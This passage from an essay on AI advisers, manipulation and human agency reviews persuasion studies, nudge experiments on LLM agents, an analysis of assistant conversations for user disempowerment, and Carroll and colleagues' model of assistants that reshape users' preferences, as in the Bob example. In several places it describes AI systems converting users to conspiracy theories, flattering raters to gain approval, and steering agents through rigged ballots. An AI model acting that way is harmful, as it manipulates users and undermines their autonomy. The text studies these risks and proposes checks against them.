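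When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. No further increase in donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about beliefs that people hold for years, but less so about a vote held the following week, because the effect only has to last until the vote. Someone who talks to an adviser every day also gives it many chances to renew the effect.

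### How well an adviser has to know the person

An AI can persuade many people without knowing much about any one of them. In the policy experiments, all the AI systems used a general strategy of providing information, and they had a clear advantage over humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. An adviser that expected to win over 48% of a town's opponents could forecast the total quite well, but it could predict whether a particular opponent would change his mind only slightly better than chance.

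The argument that a superintelligence governs each person's decision depends on better foresight than this. An adviser can make up for some of this shortfall by adjusting what it says during the conversation, as the pinball player adjusts during play, but only with people who keep talking to it.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, cite research suggesting that language models can reproduce many of a person's preferences from a rich enough record of what he has done. They also tested what happens when such a model chooses for him. In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 American users. A generic version received no information about the user, while a personalised one received his age, his sex, ten pages he followed and a short profile based on his posts. Both versions favoured popular pages, the generic one more strongly.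 The personalised version stayed closer to the user's tastes but covered a narrower range of topics.

The user already followed both pages in every pair, so the test had no right answer and can't show how well GPT-4o predicted anyone's choices. It does show how a system can know someone fairly well and still narrow what they are shown. Suppose a woman picks a thriller on seven evenings out of ten and a comedy on the other three. An agent that always picks a thriller will match her choice 70% of the time. One that picks comedies as often as she does, but on random evenings, will match it only 58% of the time. So an agent designed to match her choices as often as possible will never show her a comedy unless it can predict which evenings she will want one.

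The agent made these choices, so the result is about delegation. In their second experiment, Matz and colleagues also let 348 people choose for themselves from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. The items appeared in random order, in an order set by ChatGPT, or in one ChatGPT had tailored to the user. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. This is some evidence against a strong effect of presentation, though a new order could have changed which items people picked without making their lists more varied.

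### People who think an AI has predicted them

An AI can influence people by claiming to predict their choices, even if it can't. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, participants saw one box that held a dollar and another that held either three dollars or nothing. They could take both boxes or only the second. An AI had supposedly predicted their choice and put three dollars in the second box only if it predicted they would leave the first. The second box's contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes would always earn a dollar more than taking only the second.

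In the larger of two such studies, 42% to 45% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had predicted what they would do, although no AI had made any prediction. Only 15% did so when they thought the contents were random.

Leaving the dollar may be reasonable. If a predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take only the second box will earn 3*p* dollars on average, and people who take both will earn 4 − 3*p*. Taking only the second box therefore earns more on average if *p* is above two-thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to leave the dollar, since the choice can't change what is in the second box. But participants guessed that the AI was right about 62% of the time, which is too low to favour leaving the dollar even by this reasoning. Those who left the dollar gave similar estimates to those who took it.

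In another study, participants played five rounds against an AI that always "predicted" they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% still left the dollar, although each time they did so the AI had been wrong and they had earned nothing. Naito and Shirado describe the AI's growing accuracy as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for much of it is that people who kept finding an empty box learned to take the dollar.

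These experiments test belief rather than steering, since the AI recommended nothing and had no skill at prediction. The effect isn't unique to AI, because a supposed human expert had a somewhat larger effect in a set of imagined situations. But a real superintelligence might well be right more than two-thirds of the time, and residents would have good reason to believe it. If it announced that the market would win, supporters of the library might not bother to vote, and the announcement would then have helped the market win.

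### When people ask to be told

Outside experiments, people often hand over their judgment without any pressure. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to study 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The tool looked for cases in which a user risked coming to believe something false, letting the AI judge what was right, or leaving personal decisions and actions to it.

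Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word. A few came back and said they regretted it, using phrases like "it wasn't me". People seem most inclined to hand over decisions that depend heavily on their own values.

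These rates are uncertain. A version of Claude rated the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Most of the ratings also concern the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Clear signs that a user had acted against his own values appeared in about one conversation in 5,500, but many people who regret following advice won't go back to tell the adviser.

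The study measures users' reliance on Claude and doesn't show Claude steering them towards any particular result. A man who asks for a script to send to a woman he likes may just find such messages hard to write, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to somebody isn't always disempowering. But reliance makes steering easy if the adviser, or whoever controls it, ever has a result in mind. These users had asked what to do, so the adviser wouldn't need to argue them out of their opinions, as the debaters had to.

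### Rival advisers

If one adviser has too much influence, the town could use several. Each of the five plans might get an AI advocate, as each side in a trial gets a lawyer. The advocate for the library could point out what the advocate for the market had left out, and no single system would decide what residents heard.

Rivalry between advisers works best if listeners can recognise the better argument. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both persuaded them about equally well. Two equally able advocates might therefore cancel out each other's influence without leaving anyone better informed. That would still help a town worried about control, because the result would depend less on any one adviser. The advocates' influence won't cancel out if only one of them is a superintelligence.

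Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the same few companies may supply the advisers on both sides. A supplier could then favor one side by deciding which positions its systems will argue for, even if everybody had equal access to them. In the town, a superintelligence that wrote the cases for both the market and the library could make both sound sincere but make one slightly better.

Koralus's open market would let people leave an adviser they distrust, but they may not want to leave the ones that do most harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Advisers that compete for approval may therefore learn to tell people what to do, or that they are right. (Training on approval can also give an AI a reason to change what its users want, as the case of Bob shows.)

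Even perfect competition between advocates doesn't add options to the ballot. If five advocates each argue for one of five plans, none of them gains by mentioning the botanical garden, which isn't among the five, so none will. A rival adviser would be useful only if it were free to propose a sixth plan.

### A personal agent that screens the arrangement

A resident might instead have his own AI agent read the ballot. It would ignore the photographs, compare all the plans, look for any left off the ballot and tell him what it found. It wouldn't get tired at the end of a long list, and it could give the hundredth decision of the week as much attention as the first.

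But AI agents can be nudged too. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight language models play a game that psychologists had already tried on people. The player chooses between baskets of prizes and pays a small fee to see how many of each prize a basket contains. People chose a particular basket 51% of the time without a nudge and 88% when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. When the game instead suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%.

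Taking the default was a good policy, because it was the basket with the most prizes and accepting it saved the fees. With the default on offer, GPT-4o earned about 180 points a game and people about 175. So part of this "hypersensitivity" may be good sense. The suggestions are more worrying, because when one came after a model had chosen, the model sometimes abandoned its basket for a worse one. Some of the models resisted these late suggestions better than people did, so agents aren't more suggestible in every respect.

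All eight models are now old, and today's agents are far more capable. They may well do better, since an agent that can easily work out what every basket is worth has little need for a hint. But greater capability alone may not be enough, since o3-mini, which reasoned at length before answering, still took every default, and asking models to think step by step didn't remove the effect. The agent's capability also matters relative to the architect's. If both improve, the architect keeps an advantage that it lacks against people, because it can obtain a copy of the agent and test ten thousand ballots on it in private. A ballot that works on the copy will also work on everyone who uses that agent, which could be half the town.

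Sellers may already be adapting to agents. Frey and Ethayarajh studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. After the release of ChatGPT, the text of new listings became much more informative about whether an AI agent would select the product. A study with human readers found little or no such change for them. The evidence is observational, and sellers may have just copied listings that sold well. More informative listings could even help an agent choose well. But the finding shows that an arrangement can change for agents without people noticing, so a resident who looks over the ballot himself may not see what influenced his agent.

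Agents do have one defence that people lack, because they can reread a ballot without remembering the first reading. A resident could have his agent judge the five plans in all 120 possible orders, with and without the photographs, using a fresh session each time. If its recommendation changes, the arrangement is influencing it, and it can warn him. If the recommendation stays the same, the superintelligence gains nothing from those features of the ballot, at least with this agent. The test takes little computation, and the agent doesn't need to be as clever as the superintelligence to run it. The test can't reveal a plan that is missing from every version, so the agent would have to search for alternatives separately, and it might not think of the ones a superintelligence would.

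The agent also becomes a choice architect, since the resident sees only what it reports. He still gains if the superintelligence had no part in building the agent, because anyone who wants to steer him must then get past an agent he chose and can replace. If the superintelligence supplied the agent, it can still arrange his choices through what the agent reports. The town could test agents before relying on them by mixing a few rigged ballots with fair ones and seeing which agents flag the rigged ones. This would catch only agents that miss tricks the town can think of.

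## Bob and the conspiracy theories: an assistant that changes the preferences it serves

Even an agent that a resident chose himself, and that reads every ballot fairly, may change what he wants. If he gets his news from it every morning for ten years, the news will shape his wishes, and the agent will then recommend whatever suits the wishes it helped form. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Their model drops the usual assumption in AI training that people's preferences stay the same.

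The opening example is Alice, who asks her AI assistant to keep her healthy and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should obey her first request or her second. The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence her, because it may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She then eats badly, feels fine about it and is truly satisfied with the assistant, although her earlier self might be horrified.

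### Scores that depend on the state of mind

In the model, a person's state of mind is part of the world that the AI acts on. At each step, the AI's action may change the person's circumstances, his state of mind or both. In each state of mind, he has a separate set of scores for everything the AI might do, including what it might do when he is in a different state of mind. For example, a sober man can give a very low score to an assistant handing him his car keys when he is drunk, but may give it a high score once he is drunk.

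The model has a set *S* of circumstances, a set Θ of states of mind and a set *A* of actions the AI can take. If the circumstances are *s*, the state of mind is θ and the AI does *a*, then *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the next circumstances are *s*′ and the next state of mind is θ′. The step's score under θ is *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′). The standard model of an AI that learns from rewards has one scoring rule, but this model has one for each θ and does not specify which of them the AI should maximise.

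A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does in every situation it might meet. It is optimal for a state of mind if no other policy has a higher expected total by that state's scores. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every state of mind the person could reach. If Alice's changes of mind never affected what the assistant ought to do, one policy would be optimal for every state of mind she could reach, and nobody would need to choose between those states of mind.

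### Three days with Bob

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Each day his assistant can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist the next day, or leave him alone, which returns him to his usual self. Bob scores the assistant's actions very differently in these two states of mind.

| | Assistant leaves him alone | Assistant shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 10 | −100 |
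| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Usual Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while conspiracy-theorist Bob wants it always to show him some, even if he stopped believing them. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the assistant maximises Bob's satisfaction, judging each day by the preferences he has on that day. Over *n* days, leaving him alone scores 10*n* points. Showing him conspiracy theories every day loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each later day, which totals 100*n* − 200. Over two days, that is 0 points, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three days, it is 100 compared with 30, so the assistant turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. It does this without malice, and would show him anything else that scored as well.

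Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change in one way and can't change back. If the average satisfaction available after the change is higher than the best available without it, an assistant that maximises satisfaction as felt will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because the person suffers the change once but enjoys the result at every later step. If a change causes 10,000 points of misery and then makes each day 10 points better, the gains make up for the misery after a thousand days. An assistant that plans ten years ahead will therefore make the change, while one that plans only a year ahead won't.

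An assistant that planned only one day ahead might therefore be safer in some ways. It would leave usual Bob alone, and it couldn't learn any kind of influence that takes a week to work. But it would also miss the long-run costs of its actions. A news feed optimized only for the next click will serve clickbait, even if readers come to distrust the feed and enjoy it less. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for that reason.

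If usual Bob could show how much he hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist by scoring the first exposure at minus a million, the other Bob could inflate his scores too, and each could keep raising them forever to get his way. Adding up their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute even for one person at different times.

### Obeying the Bob who signed up

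Another option is to ask Bob what he wants on the day he gets the assistant, and have it serve those wishes from then on. The assistant would gain nothing by changing his scores, because it would ignore the new ones. If usual Bob signs up, it would leave him alone forever.

If Bob happens to be a conspiracy theorist on the day he signs up, the assistant shows him conspiracy theories every day. Suppose he wakes up sceptical one morning, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. It will show him more conspiracy theories until he believes again, because that is what he wanted when he signed up. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him every year what he wants may not help, since after a year of conspiracy theories he will say he wants another.

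Serving someone's original wishes can also make him lose them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't doing anything about it, but an assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. An assistant that serves his original wishes will still make him a poet and keep him at it, so he spends his life miserable, pursuing an ambition he no longer has.

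### Eight ways to decide which scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, meaning rules for what an AI should maximise when a person's preferences can change. Each rule differs from the others in whose scores it counts.

| Notion | Whose scores count | What happens to usual Bob over three days or more | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person at each step | made a conspiracy theorist | rewards making people easier to satisfy |
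| Final | the person at the end | made a conspiracy theorist | ignores everyone he was on the way |
| Initial | the person at the start | left alone | locks in first wishes; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | the person he would have been at each step without the AI | left alone | also makes Derek a poet |
| Myopic | the person now, one step at a time | left alone | serves clickbait |
| Privileged | one state of mind, chosen as the correct one | depends on the choice | somebody has to choose |
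| Constrained real-time | the person at each step, but his preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | left alone | can't help anyone change for the better |
| ParetoUD | every state of mind he could reach, each with a veto | left alone | often permits only inaction |

Six of these can lead to influence that people wouldn't want. Judging by the final Bob is the most permissive, because the assistant would convert him even if it had only one day. The converted Bob gives that day 100 points, whereas the usual Bob would have given 10 points to a day of peace. Chatbots resemble this case when developers train them on people's ratings of finished answers, since flattering the rater or hiding a mistake can raise the rating. Systems that recommend videos by counting clicks are closer to the real-time notion. Both matches are loose, and no developer set out to implement either rule.

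The other two notions avoid unwanted influence through caution. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows only policies that a person would like at least as well as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among those, it selects one that can't be improved by the standards of one state of mind without getting worse by the standards of another. For Bob, only inaction passes, because usual Bob likes every other policy less.

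That seems right for Bob. Carroll and colleagues grade each notion's behaviour in five examples, and neither cautious notion gets an outright bad grade in any of them. The objection to caution comes from cases where the purpose is to change someone, as in teaching or therapy. For example, a boy who hates reading might score each lesson at −5 now but at 50 after a year of lessons. Under ParetoUD, the boy as he is now can veto the lessons. The constrained real-time notion also rules them out, because without a tutor he would go on hating books.

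### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and lies on the sofa scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy, or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but when energetic, she scores them at 100 and −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, but many people who want the assistant to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

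So no rule based only on the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues are cautious about Diana's case, since nudging her may be paternalistic and she may have a right to her evening on the sofa. But anyone who thinks the two cases differ must rely on something the model leaves out, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false.

In the model as it stands, Bob can score what the assistant does but can't directly score being turned into somebody else. If the model also let people express wishes about being changed, Bob might object to the change and Diana might welcome it. Carroll and colleagues agree that this would be useful, but they doubt that anyone could collect every morally relevant fact in practice. A superintelligence might collect far more of them than a human researcher could, but it would still need to know which facts were relevant, and Bob's two selves might disagree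 about that too.

The paper shows that each of eight plausible rules goes wrong or does too little in some case. According to the paper, this suggests that there may be no straightforward solution, but it doesn't prove that no good rule exists. The paper uses made-up scores and doesn't study real people. But it also assumes that the AI already knows every reachable state of mind and how its actions would lead from one to another, so a superintelligence that could predict Bob perfectly would still have to choose between his two selves.

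### What "do nothing" means

To say that the assistant influenced Bob, we need to know what he would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare how likely his preferences are to develop in each possible way under the assistant's policy with how likely they would be to do so if the assistant had always done nothing. If the probabilities differ, the assistant has influenced him.

This is clear enough for Bob, whose assistant can say nothing about conspiracies, but less clear for a news feed, which has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the baseline, becoming disillusioned would be the readers' "natural" development. Switching to ordinary news would then count as influencing them, and the constrained real-time notion would forbid it.

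"Doing nothing" could mean several things for a superintelligence that runs the town's buses, clinic and news. It could switch itself off, which would stop the buses. It could carry on exactly as it did yesterday, or do what a human council would have done. Another possible baseline is a history in which nobody built it, the kind used in the proposal to consult people in simulated histories.

Suppose the assistant has been showing Bob conspiracy theories for a year, and the baseline of doing nothing means continuing to show them. Stopping now counts as influence, because it would change him back. The constrained notion, which protected Bob a year ago, now forbids stopping. So does ParetoUD, the other cautious rule that protected him, because Bob the conspiracy theorist has a veto. Ivanković and Moles denied that an inherited layout is neutral when the manager knows its effects, and this baseline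 is open to the same objection.

A bad baseline makes ParetoUD too permissive instead. Suppose the assistant also orders Bob's medicine, and the baseline of doing nothing means withdrawing all its services. Usual Bob and the conspiracy theorist he could become would both score that at −500 a day. Ordering the medicine and otherwise leaving him alone is worth 10 to usual Bob and −100 to the conspiracy theorist. Ordering it and showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 to usual Bob and 100 to the conspiracy theorist. Both Bobs prefer either policy to the baseline, and neither policy is better for both of them. ParetoUD therefore permits either one, including the one that turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The prospect of losing the medicine has the same effect as the decaying bridge in Romer and Rosenthal's example, which led voters to approve more spending than any of them wanted.

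Whoever picks the baseline therefore decides much of what counts as respecting Bob. That choice amounts to deciding what he is entitled to if the assistant does nothing for him, and a formula can't settle that. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution where inaction is especially hard to define. If a superintelligence already ran much of the world, its inaction would be especially hard to define nearly everywhere. But both of the cautious notions need a baseline before they can be applied.

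### An influence budget

Instead of forbidding influence, one could ration it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid changing what people want, so developers should limit how much they do it. They compare the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. If θₜ is the person's preferences on day *t*, the gap on that day is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀),

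where E means the average over everything that might happen and *d* is some measure of distance. The AI has to keep the sum of all the daily gaps within a budget *B*, and the gap on any single day within a cap δ.

To apply this to Bob, let his usual self be 0, the conspiracy theorist be 1, and the baseline be leaving him alone. With a budget of 10 and no cap, the assistant may keep him a conspiracy theorist for ten days. Over a thirty-day month, an assistant that maximises satisfaction as felt would leave him alone for nineteen days, convert him on the twentieth and keep him a conspiracy theorist for the last ten. This would earn 1,090 points, compared with 300 for leaving him alone throughout.

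A cap of 0.1 on the gap would rule out converting Bob with certainty. But the gap compares *averages*, so the assistant could take a one-in-ten chance of showing Bob conspiracy theories all month and otherwise leave him alone. His average state would never be more than 0.1 from the baseline, so the cap would allow this gamble, and the assistant would choose it over leaving him alone because its expected score is 550. An assistant could also flip a coin to decide whether to make someone an extreme leftist or rightist, and the average might not move at all. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would fix this.

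The budget can also penalise good changes that last. If Diana comes to like exercise slightly more than she otherwise would have, say by 0.1, she uses up a budget of 10 in a hundred days. The trainer would then have to let her enthusiasm lapse. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point and leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline open, so this problem doesn't refute the general idea. A rule that counted each change once, rather than every day it lasted, would work better for Diana.

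One of the other limits they propose protects Bob better than the budget does. It forbids an AI to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. This rules out false conspiracy theories but allows honest encouragement to exercise, so it distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which the numbers couldn't do. Another limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, would endorse what happened. This doesn't protect Bob, because once converted he endorses all of it.

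A rule about facts doesn't help when nobody is mistaken, and residents can come to love the superintelligence's temporary market without believing anything false. Only a limit on influence applies to them, and that limit depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline varies with the context. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor rather than minimal intervention. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when people's existing preferences involve harm such as addiction. Under that baseline, an assistant would be limited in helping someone out of conspiracy theories he already believed, just as Bob's assistant is limited in drawing Bob into them.

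### Whether agency needs a rule of its own

The contest essay on AI and human agency argues, much more bleakly, that AI systems which faithfully serve people's intentions will end up depriving them of control over the world, even if the systems never seek power. According to the essay, people's intentions come from biological and social influences, a superhuman AI would become another of these influences, and nothing in human biology firmly limits how far such influence can go. People might not notice, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

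The essay illustrates this with a simulation. A simple artificial agent repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI works out the best action and nudges that action's value slightly. In one version the nudge is a two-hundredth as strong as the random drift, yet over 10,000 steps the agent increasingly settles on a single action. Freezing the AI's knowledge of the agent's original values makes little difference.

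This is less surprising than it sounds. Random steps mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to a distance of about 100 steps. A push of one two-hundredth of a step each time, always in the same direction, adds up to 50 steps. So a tiny push can matter if it is persistent, as it could be from a system that talks to somebody every day. But the simulated agent's values follow the AI's nudges by design, so the result doesn't show that people would respond in the same way. Real people also have other influences, and the measured effects of talking to a persuasive AI mostly faded within months. The simulated agent also did better by its own measure with the AI than without it, so any argument that this is a loss has to rest on the value of keeping options open.

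The essay proposes scoring agency separately from everything else and penalising, perhaps infinitely, any action that makes one of a person's goals less attainable. Under an infinite penalty, an assistant could never help a student enrol in medicine, because choosing medicine gives up some chance of becoming a concert pianist. *Position* (2024), a conference paper with the same central argument, claims only that long-term agency may be a more robust standard, which developers may have to optimise for explicitly.

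One critic replied online that a separate rule to protect agency is unnecessary. The critic argued that people want to choose among several good options, so an AI that has learned what they value will arrange the world that way, and protecting agency is a small part of getting values right. A defender of the essay answered that an AI weighing agency against other goals will keep giving up agency for those goals, and that human values are too flexible to prevent this. Bob's case partly supports the defender. If the assistant can change what Bob values, it can also change how much he values having options, and he won't miss them afterwards. Locking in his original wish for options seems less bad than locking in his views, since he could still change his mind about almost everything else.

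Another reader observed that cities, capitalism, religion and the mass media also deplete agency. If so, a baseline without AI still includes other influences on people.

### How people manage without a theory

Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful than one might expect from their examples. They point out that people generally help one another in acceptable ways, although nobody has a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences will change. Parents make children practise the piano, and friends talk each other out of bad marriages. Societies also hold elections despite proofs that no voting rule has every desirable property. So AI assistants might learn to make acceptable trade-offs even if no one can define the best ones.

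This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an assistant must wait until philosophers agree. It is most convincing for an assistant with about as much influence as a friend. A friend who takes Bob birdwatching hasn't compared a thousand hobbies to find the one that would make him easiest to please. Bob also has a sister, who will tell him if birdwatching has made him unpleasant to be around. We developed our sense of what help is acceptable by dealing with helpers who couldn't foresee much and who had rivals.

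The town could keep some of those conditions on purpose. For example, it could bar the system that advises Bob from also advising his sister, so that at least one person close to him could judge how he had changed without having been changed by it herself.

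## The kind master: whether power that is never used still governs

Suppose Bob's assistant could turn him into a conspiracy theorist at any time but never does, and Bob lives as he wants. Political philosophers disagree about whether someone in his position is free. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. The slave chooses his own work, friends and bedtime. The master could stop him at any moment but never gives an order.

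Republican philosophers, who follow a tradition from ancient Rome unrelated to the American party, say that a kind master's slave is unfree. The philosopher Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans thought of slavery as dependence on a master's will, however much latitude the master allowed. In an interview with Persuasion, he said that having a boss was what made you unfree.

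In Pettit's terms, an agent *interferes* with a choice if it removes an option, penalizes one, misrepresents one, or credibly threatens to do any of these. He counts agenda-setting as a way of removing options. An agent *dominates* someone if it can interfere more or less at will in choices that matter for a decent life, such as what to say, where to live and whom to see. For example, an employer who could sack his staff for their political views dominates them even if he lets them say what they like at election time, because they speak only with his permission. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes an older definition of Pettit's that also requires the dominating agent to be able to interfere with impunity.

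By this standard, a superintelligence that could rearrange every choice in the town, and that nobody could stop, would dominate the residents even if it never touched a ballot and they had no idea of its power. Pettit does require that the dominating agent know it can interfere, so a superintelligence that hadn't yet noticed it could swing votes wouldn't dominate anyone, though it would presumably notice soon.

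### Freedom as being left alone

On the rival view, as Moen describes it, you are free to do something as long as no one prevents you from doing it. The kind master prevents nothing, so his power alone doesn't make the slave unfree. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, the best-known defenders of this view, also count likely interference as a loss of freedom. Goldwater notes that they accept that how unfree the slave is depends on how likely his particular master is to interfere. Most masters interfere sooner or later, so most slaves are very unfree on this view too. The slave may also be unable to combine some actions. He could visit his brother or insult his master, but probably not both.

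On this view, how free the residents are depends on how reliable the superintelligence is, and for how long. If there is a 1% chance each year that it starts to interfere, the chance that it will do so within fifty years is about 40%. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the fifty-year chance is about one in 20,000, and Carter and Kramer could call the residents almost as free as if it had no power over them. Pettit agrees that the likelihood of interference matters, but he thinks the power itself is a separate concern, however unlikely its use.

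It is hard to tell which side is right when the master is human, because people who have power over others tend to use it. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether the two accounts identify the same thing or two things that usually occur together. A reliably benevolent superintelligence would separate the two, since it would have enormous power but would almost certainly not abuse it.

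If a superintelligence reliably leaves people alone only because it wants to, they still depend on its will. If its builders gave it values that it can't change, it is less clear that it could interfere "at will", because nothing could make it want to. But if the builders can still change those values, the residents depend on the builders instead. Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit is answering, thinks this dependence on people is what matters. He objects to standing below another human being, and remarks that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people". On his view, residents might have a complaint against the directors of a company that ran the superintelligence, but not against a superintelligence that nobody ran. That seems wrong for the town, because residents lose as much from a rewritten ballot whoever rewrites it.

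Critics reply that if unused power makes people unfree, nobody is free, since Bob's neighbours could always gang up on him. Carter and Shnayderman, in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, reject a related view, that the mere possibility of a constraint makes someone unfree. Pettit distinguishes an agent that *can* interfere from the possibility that such an agent will *come to exist*. Bob's neighbours aren't a group and don't know that the others would join in, so they are only a risk. A superintelligence that runs the town's elections dominates the town, while one that someone may build in ten years, or that may later gain access to the elections, is only a risk. Taking away a system's means of interfering therefore helps even on the republican view, although someone still has to guard against the system regaining them.

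### Matters that never come up

Unused power can also affect what people ask for. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues for measuring power by who won open disputes. They argued that power has a second face, which keeps some matters from becoming disputes. Their example is a professor who decides to attack an old university policy but then says nothing at the faculty meeting, though nobody has outvoted or threatened him. He may fear that he will look disloyal, that nobody will support him, or that a committee will shelve his proposal.

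In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third kind of power, which shapes what people want so that they have no grievance to suppress. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against dirty air in 1949, while Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson thought the company had to do little because its reputation for power kept the issue from coming up for years.

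Residents could keep quiet around a superintelligence in the same way. Someone who wants to take control of the buses away from it may say nothing because he assumes that it has already thought of his arguments and that his neighbours will side with it. He may stay silent even if the superintelligence would welcome his proposal.

Neither theory requires the powerful party to intend this. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that people may raise barriers to a public dispute "consciously or unconsciously". But they did require a conflict, even if only in the form of private grievances, and in 1974 Lukes required one between what the powerful want and what is really in other people's interests. A superintelligence that leaves the botanical garden off the ballot because the soil is poisonous has no such conflict with the residents, so under either theory it has not exercised power over them. In 2005 Lukes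 revised his view to treat power as a capacity, which its holder may never use and may use for other people's good.

The revision makes sense for a benevolent architect. If power requires a conflict with people's real interests, someone must first decide what those interests are, and Bob's two selves would give different answers. On Pettit's account, no one has to decide this, because domination doesn't depend on whether the agent's aims are good.

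### The key to the sweet cupboard

In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) applies the republican complaint to nudges. He says A has *alien control* over B if A has the power to influence B's life and B doesn't control that power. The usual defence of nudging, that it leaves every option open, doesn't answer this complaint, because the kind master leaves every option open too. Showing that nudges give people what they want doesn't answer it either, because people can object to being under someone's power even when that power benefits them.

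But not all power over someone is alien control. In an example Schmidt takes from Pettit, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the sweet cupboard and can have it back at a day's notice. The partner then interferes with his choices, but on terms he set. If he couldn't get the key back, he would only have consented once to losing control. By the same reasoning, a town that votes to let a superintelligence write its ballots keeps control only if it can take the job back.

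A person can also control something without doing anything. A rider can leave the reins alone when her horse is already going her way, or let it wander when she has no destination in mind. She is still in control, because she would pull the reins if she wanted to go somewhere else. So residents don't need to supervise every ballot, as long as they would notice one they objected to and could do something about it.

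For people to notice nudging, it must be transparent. Schmidt adopts the philosopher Luc Bovens's test of whether a watchful person could, with reasonable effort, spot a particular nudge and understand what it is for. Announcing the general method isn't enough, since a government could announce that it was using subliminal messages and nobody would be able to spot one. Requiring everyone to notice every nudge would be too much, because people are absent-minded.

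Nudges may still work after people notice them, although critics suspect otherwise. Schmidt cites a 2015 study by Loewenstein and colleagues on advance directives, which are instructions for one's future medical care. Telling people about the default didn't make it less effective. Schmidt finds this encouraging, but it also means that disclosure may do little to reduce an architect's influence over each person. The main use of disclosure is to let people object together and have the arrangement changed.

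Schmidt follows Pettit in holding that this requires democratic control. Citizens need an equal share of control over the direction of policy, through courts and regulators as well as elections. Few citizens have time to check what the government does, so specialised groups, such as consumer bodies and patients' organisations, do much of the checking. Schmidt thinks nudges suit this kind of control quite well, because schools and hospitals can design their own, and individuals can sometimes choose which default applies to them.

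He even argues that people worried about alien control should want more public nudging. Companies already nudge customers in secret, and a democratic government can push back, for instance by requiring social networks to make stricter privacy settings the default. If sellers were using powerful AI systems on the town's residents, the town might want a superintelligence of its own for a similar reason, but this would reduce alien control only if the town could control that superintelligence.

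### A public that can't follow the architect

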